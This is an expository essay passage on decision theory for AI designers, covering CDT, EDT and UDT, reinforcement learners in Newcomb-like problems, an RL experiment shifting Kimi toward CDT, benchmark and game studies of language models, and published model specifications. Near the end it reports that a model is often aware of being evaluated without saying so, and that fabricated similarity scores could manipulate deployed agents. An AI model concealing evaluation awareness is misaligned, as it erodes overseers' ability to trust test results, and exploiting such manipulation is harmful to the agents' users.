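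The extra money doesn't show that the wider boundary is correct. Suppose we define an agent as a set of genes, so that identical twins are a single agent. A theory built on this definition would tell twins to cooperate with each other. Pairs that followed it would do better than pairs of causal decision theorists, but few people would conclude that twins are one agent.

A defender of FDT can answer that the genetic definition leads to false predictions. Identical twins often choose differently, so a twin who relied on it would sometimes cooperate and find that the other had defected. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input always choose alike. This is a good answer, but it supports the algorithmic view because the view gives accurate predictions, not because agents who adopt it win more. Causal decision theorists can also accept every prediction about the copy and still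 regard the copy as someone else.

A designer can avoid this dispute when one company's program will run on both machines, because changing the code changes what both do, wherever we draw the boundary of the agent. The dispute remains when the other program comes from a rival who merely thinks in the same way.

### Self-endorsement

Another proposal is to look for a theory that still comes out best when a designer uses it to choose an agent's decision procedure. Suppose the designer must install an agent that follows CDT, EDT or UDT, and that the UDT agent would share the designer's prior. A theory passes if a designer who follows it ranks no other agent above the one that follows the same theory. In the last row of the table, a predictor has forecast with 99% accuracy whether the designer would install a one-boxing or a two-boxing agent, and has already filled opaque boxes based on that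 forecast.

| Situation | A CDT designer installs | An EDT designer installs | A UDT designer installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors or copies | any of the three | any of the three | any of the three |
| Opaque boxes, predictor reads the finished code | EDT or UDT | EDT or UDT | EDT or UDT |
| Transparent boxes, predictor reads the finished code | UDT | UDT | UDT |
| Opaque boxes, predictor has already forecast the designer's choice | CDT | EDT or UDT | EDT or UDT |

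As we saw earlier, CDT fails in the second row and EDT fails in the third. Every theory passes in the last row. The CDT designer can't affect the forecast and gains $1,000 by installing a two-boxer. For the other two designers, installing a one-boxer is strong evidence that the large box is full.

The result also depends on what the designer expects. With opaque boxes, CDT passes only if the designer is nearly certain that the prediction has already been made. UDT passes in all four rows, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose that, with probability s, the agent will never see the transparent boxes and will instead meet a trading partner who reads the agent's code and pays $1,000,000 to any agent that updates on its observations. The UDT agent's advantage over an updating agent with the boxes is $979,010, so a UDT designer who believes s is above about 49% will choose an updating agent instead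 of UDT.

Supporters of UDT can object that the trading partner is unfair because she responds to how the agent decides. That may be a good reason to ignore her when judging whether an agent is rational. But excluding her means that UDT endorses itself only among problems its supporters have selected, and a designer who expects such partners can't leave them out.

Many theories can pass the test. The successor of CDT passes because it builds agents with the same cutoff. A successor with an 8am cutoff is as stable as one with a 7am cutoff, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Poor theories can also pass. For example, someone who expects every pattern to break can reason that this expectation has nearly always failed before, so it will succeed next time.

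Passing is therefore weak support for a theory. A failure is more useful to a designer because it shows that the agent may not stay as it was built. For example, a designer who expects a CDT agent to replace its own decision procedure may prefer to choose the replacement.

### Agreement between criteria

If every serious criterion ranks the same program first, a designer can install it without deciding which criterion is correct, and so doesn't need a C₂ to choose between them. The criteria often agree when outsiders will read the finished code. For example, designers who follow CDT, EDT or UDT all install a program that refuses in the simple blackmail case, and one that one-boxes in the second row of the table.

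EDT and CDT agents that learn from experience may also come to make the same choices. Demski suggests in the MIRI/OP exchange that what they learn to do in Newcomb's problem depends on how well the predictor knows them. If the predictor knows better than the agent what the agent will choose, the EDT agent learns to one-box because its choice remains evidence about the prediction. The CDT agent also learns to one-box, because no experiment it can run will show that its choice doesn't cause the prediction. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, both agents learn to take both boxes, because once an agent knows its own choice, making it provides no further evidence about what the boxes contain.

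Demski notes that the claim about CDT depends on assumptions that some people would dispute. The claim also requires many rounds of the same problem, which a designer can arrange in training but not in a one-off negotiation.

In other cases, such as Demski's example of voting, the considerations that divide the theories largely cancel out. EDT seems to give a voter a stronger reason to vote than CDT does when the voter's choice is evidence about how many others will vote. But if unusual ideas about decision theory are what would change someone's vote, their choice is evidence only about the few other voters whom the same ideas would move. They should therefore act mostly as if they controlled a single vote, though Demski suspects that this reasoning may underestimate the effect.

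A designer who relies on agreement between criteria still has to decide which criteria are serious. CDT, EDT and UDT all rank options by expected value, but a designer could instead rank code by its worst possible result. That designer would install two-boxing even if the predictor will read the code, because a two-boxing agent can't get less than $1,000 and a one-boxing agent gets nothing if the predictor errs. The designer can exclude this criterion as far too cautious, but that requires a standard for judging criteria, which agreement was meant to make unnecessary. However, this standard is much weaker than the one needed to choose between CDT and EDT, and far more people would accept it.

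### Principles accepted on reflection

In *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that we can't determine how to form beliefs or make decisions from performance alone. They consider several possible meanings of "winning" and find that each gives little guidance.

One possible justification for the designer's criterion is that it avoids sure losses. Some standard arguments for assigning exact probabilities and maximising expected utility show that anyone who does otherwise may make a series of choices that is sure to leave them worse off. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, these arguments show only that an agent should behave as if it had some prior and some utility function. They don't establish which prior, or how the agent should decide. An agent that assigns events ranges of probability instead of exact ones can also avoid sure losses by picking a plan that the ranges permit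 and keeping to it.

Another possible justification is good performance in the long run. Many learning algorithms come with a proof that their results approach the best possible as data accumulate. The proofs assume that the learner can observe how well it did and try again after a mistake. These assumptions fail for someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, who sees only indirect signs of success and may not survive a failure.

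Past success is more familiar, but it is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made the method work before is still operating. We need to justify believing that it is, and if we appeal to the past success of our methods for forming such beliefs, we are back in a regress. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Yudkowsky's version of this problem for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The hypothesis that the razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops fitted all the evidence up to that date, and we have to use the razor to reject it as needlessly complicated.

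Finally, some people judge a theory by whether it recommends what they already think is right. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that intuitions can tell us which acts have good consequences. But if we count it against a theory simply that it recommends an act we dislike, we are no longer judging the theory by consequences. Writers on decision theory often do this when they present a verdict they find obvious as a case of one theory outperforming another.

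DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that our beliefs and decisions must rest on principles, such as Occam's razor, that we accept for some reason other than their results. A reader objected that these principles do depend on results, since we would give up any that tended to produce false conclusions. But we would need some principle for weighing evidence to discover that the conclusions were false, so we would still have to accept at least one principle for some reason other than its results.

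People who reflect carefully on decision theory still end up with different principles. Many find it hard to deny that we should care only about what our choices bring about, or that nobody should knowingly accept a certain loss. Another attractive principle is that an agent should act as it would have wanted to commit itself in advance to act. These principles conflict in the Bomb case, and careful people have given up different ones.

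A designer who has settled on principles may still not know which decision procedure to install. Garrabrant partly believes that an ideal reasoner would be an updateless follower of EDT that identifies with its algorithm, but he warns that an agent with limited powers can cause a catastrophe by pretending to be ideal. Demski responds that true principles of rationality should be sound guidance for limited agents too, so the conflict is a sign that we still lack the right concepts.

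DiGiovanni and Clifton prefer to suspend judgement when their principles don't settle a question. They expect this to leave impartial altruists without guidance on many questions about the distant future. A designer can suspend judgement about which theory is correct but not about how to write the code, because any system the company releases will make decisions in some way.

### Weighing theories by one's confidence in them

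A designer who can't settle on one theory could give some weight to each, as in the earlier wager between CDT and EDT. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) asks how someone should act when they are unsure about norms and not just about facts. In the two-developer game with r at 0.9, cooperating code is worth 2.7 under EDT and defecting code 1.4. A causal developer who thinks the rival's agent has a 60% chance of cooperating would value them at 1.8 and 3.4. A developer equally confident in both theories who averages these figures gets 2.25 for cooperating code and 2.4 for defecting code, so they install the defecting code.

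But averaging is itself a rule that the developer might doubt. A more cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest value that any theory gives. It gives 2.025 for cooperating code and 1.9 for defecting code, so it favours cooperation. If the developer has equal confidence in the two rules, they need a further rule for combining the results, and may have the same doubts about that one. We can apply both rules to the results of the previous round, again and again:

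| Round | Cooperating, by averaging | Cooperating, by caution | Defecting, by averaging | Defecting, by caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.250 | 2.025 | 2.400 | 1.900 |
| 2 | 2.138 | 2.081 | 2.150 | 2.025 |
| 3 | 2.109 | 2.095 | 2.088 | 2.056 |
| Limit | 2.100 | 2.100 | 2.067 | 2.067 |

By the third round, both rules favour cooperation, and even the lower figure for cooperation is above the higher one for defection. The regress never ends, but its figures approach a limit. Each program's later figures always lie between its two figures from the round before, so further rounds cannot reverse the ranking. The developer can therefore stop after three rounds and install cooperating code.

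The figures are sure to converge like this under certain conditions. The developer must be considering finitely many rules, each of which gives an answer in every case, and those answers must not jump when the values change slightly. The developer's confidence in each rule must be the same at every level, and all the values must be on one scale. The developer must also be certain that whenever the rules disagree about a program, its true value lies strictly between the highest and lowest figures.

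A rule that looks only at the lowest figure violates the last condition. If the developer gives 1% of their confidence to that rule and 99% to averaging at every level, the value of each program eventually falls to the lowest figure that either theory gave it, which is 1.8 for cooperating code and 1.4 for defecting code, so a rule with hardly any support determines the outcome. If the developer also gives some confidence to a rule that looks only at the highest figure, the range never narrows. Convergence therefore doesn't remove the need for a stopping point, because the developer has to be certain of the conditions that exclude such rules.

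The philosopher Brian Weatherson denies that there is any right or wrong way to respond to uncertainty about norms. On his view, the only norms are about what to do, so there is no hierarchy of rules and the regress ends. But a developer who doesn't know whether CDT or EDT is correct can't use this view to decide which program to install.

### If no criterion is correct

All of this assumes that there is a correct criterion. The online essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there probably isn't one. It compares disputes about the best decision theory to disputes about the best programming language, rather than to disputes about the chemical structure of benzene.

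The essay lists eight things someone might mean by calling one decision theory better than another. They might be asking which choice would turn out better if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the last moment. In Newcomb's problem, that is two-boxing, because the miracle comes too late to affect the prediction. Or they might be asking which agents actually do better, in which case the answer is one-boxers. The essay argues that nothing remains to debate once we specify which question we are asking.

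Two of the eight questions are about programmers. One is whether programmers who code their agents to prefer one choice produce more successful agents than those who code them to prefer another. As we saw in the two-developer game, the answer depends on what we hold fixed, so the designer still has to decide which comparison to care about.

Readers of the essay disputed its conclusion. One pointed out that before modern chemistry, people classified materials in many ways, each useful for some purpose, and could easily have concluded that no classification was best. This reader expects similar advances in decision theory because much confusion remains and there has already been much progress. Another replied that the comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents or make good predictions, and that most debates about decision theory have a different aim. Designers do want to build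 useful agents, so they have more reason than philosophers to hope for an answer.

Another reader questioned whether outcomes are all that matters. Suppose someone buys a sedan for $10,000, pays $5 to exchange it for a motorcycle and another $5 to exchange that for a sports car, and then sells the sports car for $9,995. They have lost $15, but they may have enjoyed driving all three. People can also have preferences about how a decision is made. A designer might accept a slightly lower expected payoff for code that others can check, and comparing winnings would not show that this was a mistake.

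An anti-realist designer can treat a criterion much as they treat their values. They can work out its consequences, test it against cases, revise it, and then build an agent that follows the result. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the same of their own principles, which people can reflect on and improve without assuming there is an independent truth about them. For this designer, confidence in a theory means confidence that they would accept it after more thought, since there is no fact about which theory is correct. A designer who is unsure which theory they would accept can weigh the candidates on that basis. If the members of a design team would still accept different theories after more thought, none of them is mistaken, and they have to bargain or vote.

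### Where a designer can stop

A designer with a release date, realist or not, can start from agreement among the criteria, because this requires the least commitment and covers most cases in which outsiders read the finished code. Where the criteria disagree, as in the two-developer game, the designer has to accept something without further support, such as a principle, a preference between comparisons, or a rule for weighing theories. They can't settle this choice by appealing to success or self-endorsement, because they first have to say what counts as success or which situations to expect.

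Robinson's complaint about arbitrary stopping points applies to whatever developers choose, but they can estimate how much they would lose by choosing wrongly. With the figures above, a developer who installs defecting code loses 1.3 if EDT is correct, and one who installs cooperating code loses 1.6 if CDT is correct. If both losses are small compared with the loss from another day's delay, the developer can pick either program and release it.

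## Which decision behaviour training produces

A developer who trains a neural network chooses a training process that makes some patterns of choice more likely and others less likely, rather than installing CDT, EDT or UDT directly. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, a learner tries acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the acts that earned the most reward. The developer can set this up without taking a view on causes and correlations. Whether the learner one-boxes then depends on details that the developer may have chosen for other reasons.

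### A learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times, with the usual sums and opaque boxes. In each round it takes only the large box with probability p, and training adjusts p. The predictor is never wrong about anything it is in a position to know.

If the predictor has the learner's weights and the random numbers that select its act, it can predict the act itself. One-boxing then always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000. If the learner tries both, p, its probability of one-boxing, will soon rise towards 1. If the predictor is 99% accurate, each act's average payoff equals the value EDT assigns to it.

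Now suppose the predictor has the weights but not the random numbers, so it knows p but not which act the learner will draw. It fills the large box with probability p, so the average reward is $1,000,000p for one-boxing and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for two-boxing. Many learners keep an estimate of what each act earns, called an action value. If the estimates are up to date, two-boxing looks better by $1,000 whatever p is, so p falls. The box is then full less often and both action values drop, but the gap between them stays the same. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 earns $900,100 a round on average and ends up earning $1,000.

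Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use for language models, adjust the probabilities directly. After each round, the standard method raises the probability of the act it drew in proportion to the reward, and divides by that act's probability so that common acts don't gain just by being common. Raising the probability of two-boxing lowers p, so the average push on p is

p × (1,000,000p) / p − (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) / (1 − p) = −1,000

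The standard policy gradient therefore also favours two-boxing by $1,000. But the learner's expected reward is

V(p) = p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which grows by $999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1. The method finds the −1,000 and misses the +1,000,000, because it assumes that changing p changes only how often the learner takes each act, not what each act earns. (The self-locating beliefs that Cooper and colleagues propose would put the missing term back.)

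A developer can avoid the problem by searching over whole policies. The learner holds p fixed for a few thousand rounds, records its average reward, repeats this with other values and keeps the best one. It earns $1,000 a round at p = 0, $500,500 at p = 0.5 and $1,000,000 at p = 1, so the search ends at one-boxing. This works only if the predictor reads each value of p as the learner tries it. If the predictor bases its prediction on an earlier version of the learner, the boxes' contents don't depend on the value being tried, and the search ends at two-boxing. A designer who follows causal decision theory and chooses after the scan also ends at two-boxing.

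### Policies that a learner can settle on

Experimental results therefore depend on what the predictor responds to. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran unmodified learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and the algorithms learned the act with the highest expected utility. The researchers concluded that what the experimenter rewards, and how, matters most.

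Five years later, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) developed the general theory in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, for problems where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its act. They think a predictor that knows the policy is more realistic for AI than one that foresees the act, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code works out the probabilities. An outsider can also estimate the probabilities without reading the code closely, by running the program many times and counting how often it makes each choice.

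Bell and colleagues' main result concerns learners that use action values. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy is ratifiable, which means that every act it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. They assume that the learner eventually takes only the acts it rates highest, and that its ratings become accurate for the policy it settles on. If another act were better under that policy, the learner would therefore come to rate it higher and start to take it. When the predictor knows p, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so the learner can't settle on one-boxing, although one-boxing earns far more.

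This requires the learner to keep trying both acts. If it stops, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the acts it still takes are equally good, which is trivially true of any policy that always takes the same act. A learner that happened to one-box early on and then stopped trying the alternative could keep one-boxing forever.

Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a developer randomly chooses each day whether a car drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same either way, and the experiment may well favour careful driving. Once many careful cars are on the road, people learn that the cars give way and start cutting them off. Drivers have bullied timid self-driving cars. Giving way may still be the best response each time someone cuts in, just as two-boxing is the better act once the boxes are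 full or empty, but drivers cut in more often when they know the car will give way.

Learning sometimes succeeds in these problems. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the only ratifiable policy. In a lopsided version, dying in Aleppo is worth 5, and the best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, a learner that chose acts it rated higher more often, but not always, reliably found this policy as long as its randomness decreased slowly enough.

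But a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, never gives its actions equal probability, so it can't settle in the original version. Bell and colleagues also tested learners on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the learner's own probabilities, scoring 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The learners kept switching between the three moves in increasingly long cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that such learners never settle. If so, the behaviour of the AI a developer releases depends partly on when training stopped.

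A learner can also settle on an inferior ratifiable policy. Suppose it plays a game with a copy that chooses independently with the same probabilities. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because switching to A against a copy that chooses B earns nothing. The learner may therefore settle on B and get 1, although always choosing A would earn it 2.

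Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to later work, so the calculation above covers only the simplest case. They suggest that a learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies, but they don't know how practical this would be.

### An agent that compares whole policies

For an experiment reported in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies by design. The agent can leave some questions without probabilities. It considers every answer it can't rule out and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

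In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1 and the large box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads p and has accuracy α, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that it predicts one-boxing with probability exactly p. One-boxing is the better policy if α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

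The agent didn't learn to one-box. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say there is nothing to learn in this setting. Its caution made no difference because nothing about the problem was uncertain. It one-boxed because it compared values of p and accounted for how the prediction would change with p. An ordinary learner that uses action values would have to discover that dependence, and Bell and colleagues' theorem explains why it doesn't.

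Another of their experiments shows how this caution bears on the choice of a prior. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay $1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better machine also occasionally costs $1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary agent whose prior put the risk at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, against 4% for the cautious agent. An ordinary agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the cautious one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent's median loss relative to the best possible play was 39.6, against 0.4 for an ordinary agent with the right prior. A designer who doubts the prior can use the cautious agent for protection, but it can do much worse if the prior was right.

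### When an overseer scores the act

In these examples the reward is the money itself. Developers also train agents on ratings from a person or another model, and the rater's decision theory can then matter. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses agents that try to get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer wants each score to reflect how much good the act did, which it sometimes has to estimate. So the agent needs a decision theory to choose its act, and the overseer needs one to calculate the score.

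Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the overseer sees which boxes the agent took but not the money. An overseer who follows EDT scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. An overseer who follows CDT scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, however likely they think it is that the large box was full. The agent's act causes the score, so even a CDT agent will one-box for an EDT overseer.

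If the overseer counts the money before giving a score, the score is the amount of money. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory, not the overseer's.

| Agent follows | Overseer follows | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | two boxes | two boxes |
| CDT | EDT | two boxes | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | two boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |

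A causal decision theorist who sees only the agent's act accepts that two-boxers usually leave with less money than one-boxers. If they score each act by what they believe it earned, they will train the agent to one-box. To train a two-boxer, they have to give the higher score to the agent they believe has less money.

Oesterheld concludes that a developer who wants the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent should have the overseer give scores before learning how things turned out. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. In practice, an overseer often sees part of the outcome, and then the developer has to consider both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's.

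The analysis assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either CDT or EDT. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms. The answer seems to vary even for a single algorithm. In the repeated Newcomb example, a learner that estimates the value of each action behaves like an evidential decision theorist when the predictor knows which action it will take, and like a causal one when the predictor knows only the probability of each action.

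### Training a language model against copies of itself

An experiment with a language model shows the same effect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came to favour CDT after training on twin prisoner's dilemmas because of how the experimenters calculated the reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives one of the 32 prompts they used. In it, two stalls at a fair sell the same goods, and each vendor is an instance of the same model reading the same sheet. Each vendor either holds the standard price or slashes it. Each earns 1 if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, that vendor earns 2 and the other loses 1.

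For each prompt, the experimenters drew 16 answers from Kimi and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced each answer by the difference between its score and the group's average. Suppose eight answers are "hold" and eight are "slash". Each "hold" is compared with seven other holds and eight slashes, so it scores −1/15 (about −0.07). Each "slash" is compared with eight holds and seven other slashes, so it scores 16/15 (about 1.07). The group's average is 0.5, so training makes slashing more likely.

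In any mixed group of 16 answers, slashing scores 17/15 (about 1.13) more than holding, so training never favours holding. The group's average score equals the share of answers that hold, so it falls towards zero as training goes on. Kimi is like a learner whose predictor knows p but not the act, because the other 15 answers are drawn separately from the same probabilities.

In a sample from the first step of training, Kimi deliberated at length and then held its price, reasoning that it was in effect choosing for both vendors. Training converged after 70 steps. Kimi was then 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked an open question about which decision theory is correct. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it said yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none.

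However, training changed only some of Kimi's opinions. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way, a net change in about 32% of the answers that had favoured EDT. When asked whether the users of LessWrong, a forum where most people favour one-boxing, recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that mentioning the forum was enough to make it favour cooperation again.

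The experimenters made the effect as easy to produce as they could, and they think it very unlikely that any company will train a model on exactly these games. They have no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, where the pressure may be much weaker and noisier but there may be much more training. They also think a developer might easily override the effect by training for the attitudes it wants.

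A developer could change the scoring rule so that each answer receives its group's average score and training compares groups with one another. Groups in which more answers held their price would then score higher, so training would favour holding. This amounts to searching over whole policies. A developer may not want that, given the risk of collusion mentioned earlier.

### What language models say and how well they reason

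Researchers can study what training has done to a language model by asking its opinion of decision theories, testing whether it understands them, or observing what it does in a game. These methods often give different results.

Much of the evidence on the first two comes from a dataset of Newcomb-like questions that Oesterheld and colleagues first described in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers.

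Leading models now answer nearly all the questions in that part of the test correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right by August 2026. So when a model of this kind makes a choice that looks bad under EDT, it is probably not because the model can't work out what EDT recommends.

On the attitude questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models agreed with EDT more often, and Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. But EDT and FDT often agree, so an "EDT" answer may show only that a model rejects CDT. In the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples when asked directly which theory they prefer.

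Cooper, who checked the DTBench questions, examined those on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. She set aside 16 that mix decision theory with something else. In one, an assistant notices that a program Alice is writing will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as a CDT answer, but a model could say no because it thinks the assistant has no duty to warn her. EDT and FDT agreed on 13 of the remaining 17 questions, and only two separated an EDT agent that updates on its observations from updateless theories. Scores like these therefore don't give a designer much help in choosing between EDT and UDT.

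Nobody has established why models lean this way. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll in which every major model one-boxed, suggests that people who write about decision theory online may favour one-boxing more than others do, and that the case for it may be easier to put into words. In the Kimi experiment, a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning pushed a model the other way. Developers may therefore end up with a model that leans either way without intending to, unless they counteract the drift, for example with written rules.

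### What language models do in games

The most detailed study of behaviour is *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026), in which nine language models played five games where the players' interests partly conflict. In the main experiment, each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers made up these scores and sampled each decision ten times.

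With no mention of similarity, every recent model defected essentially every time. Given a similarity score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. The much older GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

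The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests they did so mainly out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model check each piece of reasoning for 17 possible justifications. The player's own payoff was important throughout, and the welfare of both players rarely came up. Arguments of the kind Hofstadter called superrational became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as CDT recommends.

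Many of the other models treated the similarity score as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice, so they had to assume what it would do otherwise. In the earlier example of the programmer and the copied agent, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, defecting is worth 3 − 2b, so cooperating is better only when b is above 75%. Most models that considered the question assumed defection, but a few assumed the opposite choice.

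The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt named a test that the score was supposedly based on, Claude Haiku's odd pattern disappeared, and it cooperated at high rates at scores of about 60% or higher. So a designer can't infer a stable decision theory from a model's behaviour in a single version of the game.

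Most worryingly for a designer, the models cooperated at much the same rate for nearly all of the ten score sources that Kundu and colleagues named, which included moral dilemmas, personality tests, random dice rolls and coin tosses. Agreement between random sequences is no evidence about what another player will do, but only the responses of DeepSeek and Gemma reflected this. Even these two models cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a score from random sequences reached 100%.

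When the researchers used real similarity scores, based on how often two models gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected, earning 1.02 on average. When each model instead judged the other's answers and reasoning for itself, it rated the two of them as very similar, and average earnings rose to 1.62. Both players gained, but their judgments of similarity were poorly supported, since they disagreed about most of the questions. As we saw with the two developers, even a high rate of agreement doesn't show that one player's choice is evidence about the other's. An opponent that can supply an inflated similarity score could make such a model cooperate and then defect against it, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents.

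The stakes in these games were only numbers in a prompt, and a model may behave differently when it manages a real budget. It may also recognise a prisoner's dilemma as a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which includes a decision theory evaluation, reports that Mythos 5 is often aware of being evaluated and doesn't always say so. A developer who wants to know how an agent will bargain with its copies therefore needs to observe it in tasks that don't look like puzzles from the literature, and to check again after each round of training.

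## What developers can specify and what they can leave open

A developer who releases a language model chooses a policy, whether or not they know about updateless decision theory. The same weights are used for everyone, so people who send the same message get the same response, or responses drawn from the same distribution.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same question. An answer is worth 1 to each of 999 of them, and the remaining person will use it to do harm h. Answering is worth 999 − h in total and refusing is worth 0, so answering is the better policy when h is below 999. If only one sender in a million were harmful, the limit would be 999,999. A particular sender's apparent trustworthiness makes no difference if it comes from the message alone, because the harmful sender can also write, for example, that they are a nurse.

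An agent that updates on the message and considers only the current sender gets the same result. It assigns a 0.1% probability to the sender being harmful, so answering has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.001h, which is positive when h is below 999. CDT, EDT and UDT all agree, and because all 1,000 senders are real, no agent has to sacrifice anything for a world that never existed.

The calculation changes if the policy affects what people send. Let h be 500, and suppose that the harmful sender and 99 harmless ones word the question bluntly while the other 900 word it politely. Answering everyone is worth 499. Answering only the polite version is worth 900 if the harmful sender gives up when the model refuses. If he rephrases the question, it is worth only 400, because the model has turned away 99 harmless people and helped him anyway. So refusing blunt questions is better only if the chance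 that he rephrases is below about 80%. A developer who estimates the proportion of harmful senders from old messages, without asking how people will react to the new policy, will miss this effect.

Refusing at random doesn't help either. If the model answers one request in ten, a harmless person who asks once will usually get nothing, while a determined person who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. This policy is worth 99.9 − 0.65h, which is always less than the better of answering everyone and answering no one.

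### What published specifications settle

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which policy for responding to all of them would be best.

Claude still has to estimate how many senders are harmful and how much harm they could do. If it estimates that one sender in 100 is harmful when the true figure is one in 1,000, it will refuse once h passes 99 instead of 999. Anthropic has chosen the question, but Claude's answer depends on its own prior. The exercise doesn't commit Anthropic to UDT, since a causal decision theorist could also recommend it.

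Anthropic deliberately leaves this much to judgment. Its previous constitution listed separate principles, but it now explains its reasons to Claude because it thinks a model needs to understand them to judge well in situations that no one foresaw. However, outsiders will find a judgment harder to predict than a fixed rule, and an agent that wants to deter blackmail benefits from being predictable. Outsiders also can't assume that the constitution describes the Anthropic model they are dealing with. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but wrote it for the mainline models available to the public and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

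OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI likewise asks the model to use good judgment where its instructions run out, while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". But it puts more emphasis on who may decide what. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that parts of the document bind the model more firmly than others. Root-level instructions rank highest and can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden without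 an explicit instruction.

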